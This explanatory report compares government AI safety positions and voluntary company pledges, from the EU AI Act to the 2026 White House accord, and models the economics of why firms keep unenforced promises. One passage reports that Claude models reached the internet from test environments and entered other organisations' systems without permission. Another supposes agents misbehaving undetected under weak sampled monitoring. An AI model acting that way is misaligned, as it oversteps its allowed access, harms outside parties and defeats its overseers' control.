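# Government Positions on AI Safety and Voluntary Industry Commitments

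## What is a government position on AI safety, and what is a voluntary commitment?

A government's position on AI safety is what it has declared, by law, order, strategy or speech, about who should handle the risks of AI and how. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to address those risks in ways no law requires. Governments and companies have issued many documents of both kinds since 2023. The consequences of ignoring one range from none to a large fine.

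OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, works under three different arrangements. In the European Union, it has legal duties. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market, though it prefers to start with technical talks (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

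At the federal level in the United States, OpenAI and five other companies signed a pledge with President Trump on 29 September 2026 to strengthen their internal controls and submit to independent audits. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Australia mostly offers the company guidance. In December 2025 its government decided to rely on existing laws and dropped earlier plans for tougher rules on high-risk uses, as Reuters reported in *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025). The government expects developers to follow its AI Ethics Principles and its Guidance for AI Adoption, according to the law firm Mallesons.

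Some American states, including California, have passed binding laws for developers of advanced models. Australian privacy and consumer law applies to OpenAI as it does to any other business. Australia also has a binding online safety standard that covers generative AI, but it places duties on the supplier of an internet service, not the developer of the model.

### The instruments and their legal force

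Six kinds of document recur in this field. The table ranks them roughly by legal force.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who checks it | What happens on breach | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | A regulator or the courts | Fines or orders, if the statute provides for them | The legislature has to amend or repeal it |
| Executive order | A president | The agencies that receive it | Usually nothing for companies, unless the order uses a power that a statute already grants | The next president can revoke it with a signature |
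| Code of practice with legal effect | Experts whom a regulator appoints, with industry and others | The regulator | The company must prove in some other way that it obeys the underlying statute | The regulator can revise it without a new law |
| Brokered pledge | A government and the companies that sign | Often nobody with power to act | Embarrassment | A company can walk away; a new government can lose interest |
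| Guidance or standard | A public agency or a standards body | Nobody, unless a customer or contract demands it | Nothing in itself | The issuer can replace it |
| Company safety framework | The company | The company, and any outsiders it lets in | Whatever the company decides | The company can rewrite it |

An instrument can rank high in the table and still carry no penalties. Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in 2025, is a full statute, but it sets no penalties for private companies. Under it, the government relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, draw on Japan and seven other jurisdictions to argue that researchers should compare all of a country's instruments, because its best-known law may not be representative of the rest.

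Legal force does not guarantee that a government position will last. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 directed the Secretary of Commerce to have guidelines written within 270 days, and much of its text consists of similar instructions to officials. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as defunct and as applying mainly to government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Risk Management Framework, purely voluntary guidance from the same period, is still in use. It may have lasted because it required so little that nobody needed to repeal it.

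The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the hardest of the six to classify. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act for such models, appointed thirteen independent experts to draft it, and more than 1,400 participants took part. Companies are free not to sign, though the Act still applies to them, and the Commission says the code "does not impose obligations". Signing makes it easier to show compliance with the Act, because the AI Office then looks mainly at whether the company follows the code. A provider of the most advanced models that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" under *Article 55*. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

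Signing the code does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance either. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a company gains this presumption only by meeting a harmonised standard, a technical standard published in the EU's Official Journal. None exists yet for general-purpose models. A company can therefore offer the code to the regulator as evidence, but the regulator may still find it insufficient.

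Non-binding instruments are often more precise than binding ones. Schwab and colleagues coded 101 instruments from twenty jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own, including the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Of the twenty binding instruments, fifteen imposed duties without defining general-purpose AI, the class of technology at issue, while nearly half of the non-binding ones did define it. The sample excludes the United States and China, and a count of provisions measures how much governments have written, not how strict they are. Even so, a company in these places may learn more precisely what a government wants from its guidance than from its law, though it may have less reason to follow the guidance.

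Non-binding guidance can also end up in law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the AI Act takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles are not legally binding.

### Frontier models and safety frameworks

Most pledges and several laws apply only to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. Definitions vary. The commitments that the British and South Korean governments brokered at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 cover models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). California's law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The EU uses the term "systemic risk" instead of "frontier" for its strictest category, and presumes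 that a model belongs in it if training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

These differences determine which companies are covered. Mistral AI of France and Cohere of Canada both signed the Seoul commitments, which concern only frontier models, but Schwab and colleagues place both companies below California's threshold, based on published estimates of training compute. The set of models covered by the Seoul commitments also changes over time, because a model no longer counts as frontier once it falls behind the most advanced ones. California's threshold is a fixed number of calculations, so it covers more models as computing gets cheaper.

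A safety framework is a published document in which a company sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model poses them. The Seoul signatories each promised to publish one, and the text of the commitments specifies what it should contain. For example, a company worried that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon first sets the threshold at which that risk would be intolerable. It tests the model before release, and where appropriate during training, to see how close it comes to the threshold. It also lists the safeguards that would keep the risk below that level, such as changes to the model's behaviour or tighter security. If no safeguard is good enough, the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

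The obvious weakness is in the first step, where the company chooses the threshold. It does so with "input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but a company that wants more freedom can still set the threshold high or describe it vaguely. The signatories did agree that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which at least rules out one that nobody could test.

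At least twelve companies had such frameworks by late 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by independent experts. Their names include "frontier AI framework", "safety and security framework" and, in some American state bills, "safety and security protocol". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine state bills, codes and pledges and found that all nine require such a document. The instrument at the bottom of the table therefore now supplies much of the content of those above it.

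### Four positions a government can take

A government's first option is to bind companies by law, as the EU and South Korea have done. Among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only those two have a law in force that requires AI developers across the whole economy to assess large-scale risks.

A government can instead ask companies to do certain things and state that it prefers their voluntary promises to a law. The New Delhi Declaration, which more than eighty states and organisations endorsed in February 2026, stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" in a passage MeriTalk quotes. The White House accord of September 2026 is based on the same preference.

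A declared preference for less regulation is different, because the government treats the rules themselves as the problem and need not ask companies for anything in return. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation". A 2026 White House policy framework would create no new regulatory bodies and override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

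Finally, a government may have no position at all. Schwab and colleagues searched South Africa's statutes, regulatory guidance and strategy documents for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They found none, and an expert checked the result. The only candidate was a draft national AI policy, which the government withdrew in April 2026. General laws still apply there, but none sets out what the state expects of model developers.

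In practice, governments mix these positions. The Trump administration has pressed for less regulation and brokered a safety pledge in the same year. Australia is also hard to classify. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it gave up its planned mandatory guardrails but promised A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute to test and monitor AI. Australia seems to prefer less new law, along with a fairly modest set of voluntary expectations.

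Neither silence nor a declared preference for voluntary action creates a legal duty, but they differ first in what companies can expect. When seven AI companies made promises at the White House in July 2023, the announcement, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), also disclosed that the administration was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. The signatories had reason to think that rules might follow. The companies that signed in September 2026 had less reason to think so because the president opposed federal legislation, as Duball noted, although Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start". In both cases, companies could plan around the government's declared position. When a government has declared nothing, companies have to guess, and they may well guess that no rules are coming.

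The other difference is that a voluntary commitment gives the public a text to which it can hold both the government and the companies. If a government has asked companies for nothing, there are no such terms to check. The September accord contained four commitments and no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Any journalist can ask OpenAI on 1 January 2027 who its auditor is. Because the terms are public, Stan could also point out that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

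This advantage disappears if the terms are secret. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which companies give the US government access to new models before release. Three months later, a coalition was still asking the president to publish the framework behind the scheme (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Companies in such a scheme know what officials want of them, but it is hard for anyone else to tell the scheme apart from the government having said nothing.

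### Safety commitments and ethics commitments

A government may have a firm position on one class of AI harm and none on another. These harms are usually divided into safety and ethics. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of machine-learning research, defines AI safety as work on protecting highly capable systems against misuse, loss of human control, catastrophic risk and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It defines AI ethics as dealing with harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable.

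The border between AI safety and AI ethics is partly a matter of convention. *Whose Safety?* counts social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a frontier-safety problem, and acknowledges that this rule shapes its results. Transparency falls on both sides of the border. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reports that only the ethics papers in its sample discussed institutional transparency, yet the Seoul signatories promised public transparency as part of a safety pledge.

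Governments differ on whether to address catastrophic risks and violations of rights together. The EU covers both in one law. Its duties for the most advanced models address chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The American state bills that CSIS compared leave out violations of rights and define catastrophic risk by high thresholds, in the range of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The 2023 White House pledge combined testing for biological and cyber risks with research on bias and privacy. The 2026 accord, as Duball describes it, covers what models can do, whether they stay under control, and who audits the companies, so a company could keep every promise in it and still sell a hiring tool that discriminates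 against women.

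## What have AI companies promised governments?

Most of what the leading AI developers have promised governments is in four documents: the White House commitments of 2023, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct from the same year, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the White House accord of 2026. None of them sets a penalty for breaking the promises. They differ in what companies agreed to do, which models the promises cover and how much of the result outsiders can see.

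### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, President Biden hosted seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the fact sheet that AGORA preserves, they promised to:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as biological misuse and cyberattacks
- share information about managing risks with each other, governments and researchers
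- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from hackers and insiders
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities
- develop ways, such as watermarks, for users to recognise AI-generated content
- report publicly what their systems can do, where they fall short and what they are unsuitable for
- give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and loss of privacy
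- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Eight more companies made the same promises that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. At the time, the White House described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action". By July 2024, when Apple became the sixteenth company to join, the White House was calling them "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

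The promise to test comes under the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public", but none of the eight points covers what a company must do if a test goes badly. A company that found its model could help someone design a pathogen could release the model the next day and still have kept the promise to test.

The full document behind the July announcement also contains two clauses that the fact sheet omits. One limits any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models that are more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. The document gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. A company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could therefore keep releasing models without being committed to publish a report on any of them.

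The meaning of "current" is also unclear. If it refers to July 2023, almost every flagship model since then is in scope. If the frontier moves with each release, only a model that beats all its rivals is in scope, which excludes most releases. The promises to share information or fund research apply either way because they do not concern particular models.

In the other clause, the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but they did not specify which government's regulations. Congress has passed no such law, but the EU's requirements for the most advanced models overlap with the promises on testing and security. A company could therefore argue that part of its pledge has already expired, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether that is correct.

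### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's questionnaire

The Biden administration wanted its commitments to support a parallel effort by the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies that Japan chaired in 2023. On 30 October that year, the G7 leaders published a code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems. Most of its eleven actions resemble those on the White House list, including testing, security, watermarking and public reports on what a system can do. The G7 added that developers should publish their policies for governing AI risks, help write international technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property in their training material. It also put more emphasis on developers watching for incidents and misuse after release.

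Governments wrote this code and invited developers to follow it, but companies do not sign it, so at first there was no list of who had agreed to follow it. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme that partly filled the gap. Participating companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they evaluate risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round that spring.

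Every company answers the same questions, so readers can compare the answers, which is difficult when each company designs its own report. Readers can also see when a company stops taking part. However, the OECD does not audit the answers, and the questions are mainly about methods, so a company can describe its testing programme accurately and at length without disclosing what the tests found.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

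The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including most of the big American developers, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai. The British government had added more organisations to its list of signatories by February 2025.

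In one paragraph of the text, the signatories affirm eight "current best practices" that match the eight promises of the 2023 White House pledge almost point for point, as AGORA's copy shows. Companies based in Seoul, Paris and Abu Dhabi therefore made promises that the White House had first negotiated with American firms.

The Seoul commitments introduced safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. Each company agreed to publish its framework by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The White House commitments of July 2023 had set no deadline. They also covered only models that surpassed the most advanced existing ones, whereas the Seoul commitments include models that match them.

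The strongest promise in the four documents is the Seoul commitment to give up a model whose risks stay above the thresholds. But the company decides whether the remaining risk is low enough. It may also define a threshold by its safeguards or by how people will use the model, as well as by what the model can do. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish an update with their reasons.

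If a company's newest model crosses one of its thresholds, the company can add safeguards and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, shelve the model, or change the threshold. If it changes the threshold, it has promised to tell the public why. This promise constrains the company because moving a threshold just when a model reaches it would be embarrassing.

The signatories also promised to be open about how they carry out these commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share such details with "trusted actors", including their home government, defined as the government of the country where the company is headquartered. Britain helped broker the pledge, but the text gives it no explicit right to see the details of an American company's tests.

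Outside checks are optional. Each company promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess its risks and its adherence to the framework, so it could comply by saying that no outsider is involved.

### The White House accord of 2026

The accord that President Trump published on 29 September 2026 makes outside checks compulsory, at least on paper. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is two pages long, including a page of signatures. News reports call it either the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" or the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord is not limited to machines that surpass humans.

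Much of the wording appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company agreed to put four layers in place:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
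2. **An internal team.** It makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator.** It assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors.** It oversees the work, receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

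The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, but committed to them "regardless of whether this is required". In 2023 companies had described their promises as lasting until regulation arrived, but the 2026 text has no such end point.

Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump also signed, bringing the total to seven signatures. Some accounts list SpaceX instead of xAI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

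Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Both had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments, and both sell access to advanced models through their cloud businesses. Only five of the sixteen companies in the 2023 pledge joined the accord. The sixth signatory, xAI, was not part of the 2023 pledge but had signed at Seoul.

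Meta's Mark Zuckerberg began thinking about the accord only the week before, at a White House state dinner, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He then drafted it, according to the reports that Stan cites. If so, the head of one of the companies wrote terms meant to constrain his own company, which may help explain why the accord has no public reporting and left the dates for later.

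On the day of the signing, Trump spoke of a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The task force that followed, the Super Intelligence Force, is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael as vice chairs. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

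In October the task force began work on a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The accord's four layers do not include reporting incidents to the government, so the task force has already asked for more than the companies agreed to. It has no legal power to make them comply.

The deadlines for hiring an external auditor (31 December 2026) and for having minimum internal standards (31 January 2027) came out of a meeting between the task force and the six companies on 3 December. Each company is also to form its internal team and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by the end of December. The board committee's deadline is the weakest, because the companies only "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January, as the White House put it in a quote in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's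 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The order is a little odd, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the standards that the auditor would presumably check.

LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" in early December. Talks began after King Charles III invited companies and others to a meeting in Scotland, but the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. Microsoft had not signed the White House accord two months earlier.

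### From outcomes to controls

The table compares the four main documents.

| | White House commitments | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | October 2023 | May 2024 | September 2026 |
| Companies | 7, then 15 in September 2023 and 16 in July 2024 | No signatories; 20 organisations in the first OECD reporting round | 16, with more by February 2025 | 6 |
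| Main promises | Testing, security, watermarks, public reports and research | Similar, plus governance policies, technical standards and data protection | A safety framework with risk thresholds; no development or deployment if risks stay above them | Internal controls, internal team, external auditor and board committee |
| Models covered | For promises about particular models, those beyond the frontier (July 2023 text) | "Most advanced" systems | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | Frontier models, with no numerical line |
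| Reporting duty | Public reports on new models in scope | Voluntary public answers to the OECD | Public framework and updates, with exceptions | Reports to the company's own board committee |
| Deadline | None | April 2025 for the first OECD round | February 2025 for the framework | None at first; later 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Stated consequence of breach | None | None | None | None |

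In 2023, companies mostly promised things outsiders would notice, such as tested products, labelled images and published reports. The Seoul commitments retained those promises and added a written procedure for severe risks. The later accord deals almost entirely with how a company supervises itself. It has no commitments on watermarks, bias research or public reports, and no promise to stop. It also omits the protection of model weights, which both earlier pledges included as a safety measure.

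A good argument for the change is that the tests promised in 2023 take place before release, but a model can do damage during testing. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino, and Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. A report published on release day would come too late to prevent such incidents. Controls that run during training and testing might catch them, and an auditor with access to the company could check whether the controls work.

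The four layers resemble the way large companies handle their accounts. Managers run the controls, an internal team tests them, an outside auditor tests them again, and a committee of directors hears from all three. The important difference is that, under the accord, the company decides what the controls are intended to do, and the auditor assesses whether they operate as intended. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with rules the company did not write, and signs an opinion that investors can read.

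A company could choose to monitor one in every thousand tasks that its AI agents carry out. If an auditor confirmed that the system sampled tasks at that rate and that alerts reached the right people, the company would pass, even though its agents could misbehave for weeks before anyone noticed. The auditor might well criticise such a weak control, but nothing in the accord requires the company to strengthen a control that works as designed. The regular meetings between companies could eventually produce a stricter common standard. For now, the December dates require only minimum internal standards, which each company can set for itself.

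The accord and the Seoul commitments would work better together than either does alone. Auditors could test a company against the thresholds published in its Seoul framework, and the accord supplies the outside check that the Seoul text made optional. Five of the six accord signatories were among the original sixteen at Seoul. However, none of the four layers requires their auditors to examine the frameworks.

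### Which promises an outsider can check

The public can check whether companies have kept some of these promises. Anyone can look for a watermark on an image made with a company's tool, see whether the company rewards people who report flaws, and find out whether it published a safety framework before the French summit. Readers can also check the framework's content, because the Seoul signatories promised to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable risk.

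Public reports on new models are harder to judge because readers can see what a report covers but not what the company left out. The Seoul text also allows exceptions, so a missing test result could be a broken promise or a legitimate decision not to publish instructions for an attack. Similarly, the public can read a company's account of its methods in the OECD questionnaire but cannot see whether it applies them.

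Outsiders can see very little of the work that matters most for severe risks. They cannot tell how well a company protects its model weights, how hard its testers tried to make a model misbehave, or how close the model came to a threshold. Researchers who score companies on their commitments therefore rely largely on what the companies publish. The Seoul promise not to develop a dangerous model is especially hard to verify, because keeping it leaves no product to examine and the public may learn of a violation inside a company's laboratory only from an employee.

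Some promises are worded too vaguely to check, and better access to company information would not help. In 2023 companies promised to prioritise research on societal risks, but they named no budget or starting point. Even someone with a company's complete accounts could not say how much spending would count as prioritising that research. The promise to help address society's greatest challenges is even vaguer, and probably any AI company would meet it.

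The accord's dated steps, such as hiring an auditor, are easier to check than most of the earlier promises. The roadmap is the easiest to check because the companies agreed to announce it. For the rest, the public depends on what each company decides to reveal. A company could meet the December deadline with a small internal team that has no real power to delay a model. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the dated commitments that Stan lists includes publishing them.

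## Why would a company keep a promise that nobody can enforce?

A company that breaks one of these pledges immediately saves the money it would have spent on the safeguard, and it pays no fine. If it keeps the pledge anyway, it presumably expects to lose more by breaking it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1990s, mostly by looking at polluters that promise to cut emissions before any law requires it. Their main answer is the background threat, the chance that a law will follow if voluntary action fails.

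### The law that may come

Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) provides the standard model. A regulator offers to spare a polluter from legislation if the polluter cuts pollution to an agreed level. If the polluter refuses, a law may pass. The polluter therefore accepts any level that costs it no more than the expected cost of the law, which is the cost of obeying the law multiplied by the chance that it passes.

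The same reasoning applies to AI safety. Suppose that safety level *a* costs a company *a*², so each further step costs more than the last. A law would require level 10, at a cost of 100. If the law passes with probability *p*, its expected cost is 100*p*, so the company will accept any voluntary level that costs no more than 100*p*. The highest such level is 10 times the square root of *p*.

| Chance of a law (*p*) | Expected cost of the law | Highest voluntary level the company accepts |
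|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A government changes *p* when it announces its plans. The Biden administration told companies in July 2023 that it would pursue legislation. If that raised their estimate of *p* from 0.2 to 0.5, the most they would accept rose from 4.5 to 7.1. If a government rules out legislation and companies believe it, that maximum falls towards zero.

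The chance of a law will rarely fall to zero, because an American developer also has to consider the next president, the states and the EU. Even a one-in-twenty chance is enough to support level 2.2 in the example, since the first steps cost little. (If every level cost the same 10, that chance would support only level 0.5.) Federal preemption, the use of national law to displace state laws, matters for voluntary promises because it would remove some of the threat that remains when the president opposes legislation.

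The government can gain from the deal too. If it refuses to bargain at *p* = 0.5, it gets level 10 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 5. A government that cares only about the average level should prefer any agreement above 5, and the company will accept anything up to 7.1. Where they settle depends on who bargains better. In a 1997 working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli showed that with a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. If the threat is large enough, the agreement can reach the best level for society, though this isn't guaranteed.

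The example rests on several assumptions, some of them doubtful for AI:

- There is one company, it knows *p*, and it cares only about average costs.
- Safety costs the same under a promise as under a law. If the freedom to choose its own methods saved the company a fifth of the cost, it would accept 7.9 instead of 7.1 at *p* = 0.5.
- The company cannot change *p*. In practice it can lobby, and if spending 10 on lobbying cut *p* from 0.5 to 0.2, it would save 30 in expected costs.
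- Once the company has made the promise, it keeps it.

The last assumption leaves out most of the problem with unenforced pledges, and later economists dropped it.

### Acting before anyone proposes a law

Companies can act before a government offers them a deal. According to *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), people who want a law have to spend time and money organising, so if companies give them part of what they want in advance, campaigning for the rest may no longer be worth the effort. Companies usually deter competitors by making a market less attractive to enter, whereas here they deter political campaigns by making the campaigners better off.

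Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, worked out how much a company has to do to keep an advocacy group from campaigning for a law. With the costs from the example above, suppose a campaign costs the group as much as one level of safety is worth to it, and gives a law requiring level 10 a 50% chance of passing. The group then expects to gain half the distance between level 10 and the company's current level. It will refrain from campaigning only if that gain is no more than one level, so the company has to reach level 8.

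Level 8 costs the company 64, while the expected cost of the law is only 50, so the company is better off doing nothing and risking the law. If the law had only a 15 percent chance of passing, level 3.3 would be enough to deter the group. The company would then act, because that level costs 11 and the expected cost of the law would be 15. It would also act if the chance were 80 percent, because level 8.75 costs 77 and the expected cost of the law would be 80.

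A stronger threat can therefore produce less voluntary action. In this example, voluntary action falls from 3.3 to zero as the chance of a law rises from 0.15 to 0.5, then jumps to 8.75 at 0.8. This happens because half-measures don't benefit the company if the campaign goes ahead anyway, whereas a regulator that bargains can reward them. This qualifies a common view among scholars, described in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018), that voluntary approaches are most likely to work when accompanied by a strong regulatory threat.

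Companies also do not know how much it would cost their opponents to organise, so a cautious company may do enough to satisfy even a group that could campaign very cheaply. Lyon and Maxwell offer this as an explanation of why some American companies cut greenhouse gas emissions in the early 2000s, while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. Similar caution may have led companies to sign the White House accord of 2026, even though the president opposed legislation. But signing cost them little, so it is weak evidence that they feared a law.

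### Signing is easier than keeping

Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, assumed that a voluntary agreement between a polluter and a regulator has no legal force. If the polluter breaks it, the regulator can only ask the legislature for the law the agreement was meant to avoid. That law would come later, and companies usually give future costs less weight than present ones. The polluter therefore keeps its promise only if doing so costs no more than the discounted cost of the later law, including what it would spend on lobbying to soften that law.

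Suppose that the company in the worked example counts a cost in the later period at 80 percent of its full value, and ignore lobbying. The government, with *p* at 0.5, asks for level 7. The company has three options:

- refuse, and face the law now, at an expected cost of 50
- sign and keep the promise, at a cost of 49
- sign and break the promise, and face the law later, at an expected cost of 40

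The company signs the promise and then breaks it. If the government had asked for level 6, the company would have kept its promise, at a cost of 36. The highest level it will deliver is about 6.3.

In Glachant's model, the polluter will sign any agreement, however strict, because signing at least delays the law. A signature is therefore no evidence that a company intends to comply. The regulator responds by asking for less, and in the simplest version of the model it sets the target low enough that even the most impatient polluter it might face would comply.

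A legislature that gives way easily to lobbying passes weak laws, which makes a voluntary agreement look better by comparison. But it also gives companies less reason to keep the agreement, because the punishment for breaking it is a weak law. In the case of pollution, Glachant found that voluntary agreements do best relative to legislation when the legislature resists lobbying and the polluter is patient, or when neither is true.

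AI companies are probably impatient by the standards of these models. A developer that expects the next two years to decide who leads the market may give little weight to a penalty two years away. The EU's power to fine AI companies, for example, came two years after its AI Act.

Political scientists reached a related conclusion by studying how industries govern themselves. They call the possibility of state intervention the "shadow of hierarchy". In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, Héritier and Eckert (2008) studied environmental self-regulation by European industry and found that the threat of legislation prompted companies to regulate themselves. Once the companies had headed off the law, however, they carried out their promises under only a weak threat of legislation.

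In the worked example, a company may agree to level 7 while lawmakers are drafting a bill and *p* stands at 0.5. The bill's sponsors then turn to other issues, and *p* falls to 0.1. Even if it does not discount the future, the company would now rather face that small risk than go above level 3.2. The promise stays on its website, but the company no longer has an incentive to keep it. A government that wants level 7 has to keep the threat of legislation credible after the company signs, for instance by setting a date on which it will review compliance and decide whether to legislate.

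### Free riding on other companies' promises

A law on frontier AI would apply to many companies at once, so all of them would benefit if some of them prevented it. Each company is therefore tempted to leave the work to the others. Segerson and Miceli found that this temptation can make an agreement less likely.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical polluters. Each emits 10 units and earns 100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16, and threatens to tax both firms if they don't reach that target voluntarily. If both take part, each cuts 2 units and earns 96. If only one takes part, it has to cut all 4 units and earns 84, while the other cuts nothing and still earns 100. If neither takes part, the tax leaves each with 64.

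If a firm expects the other to take part, it will stay out, because it earns 100 that way instead of 96. If it expects the other to stay out, it will take part and earn 84 rather than 64. The likely result is that one firm does all the work and the other free-rides. The industry still meets the target, but at a higher total cost than if the two had shared the work. With a stricter target of 12 units, the firm acting alone earns only 36, the same as under the tax, so the agreement may collapse.

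This is a fairly hopeful result for pollution, but it depends on emissions adding up, so that one factory can cut 4 units to make up for another that cuts none. Careful testing at Anthropic does not make another developer's untested model less dangerous. If lawmakers respond to the worst accident in the industry, a careful company may pay for its safeguards and still face the new law.

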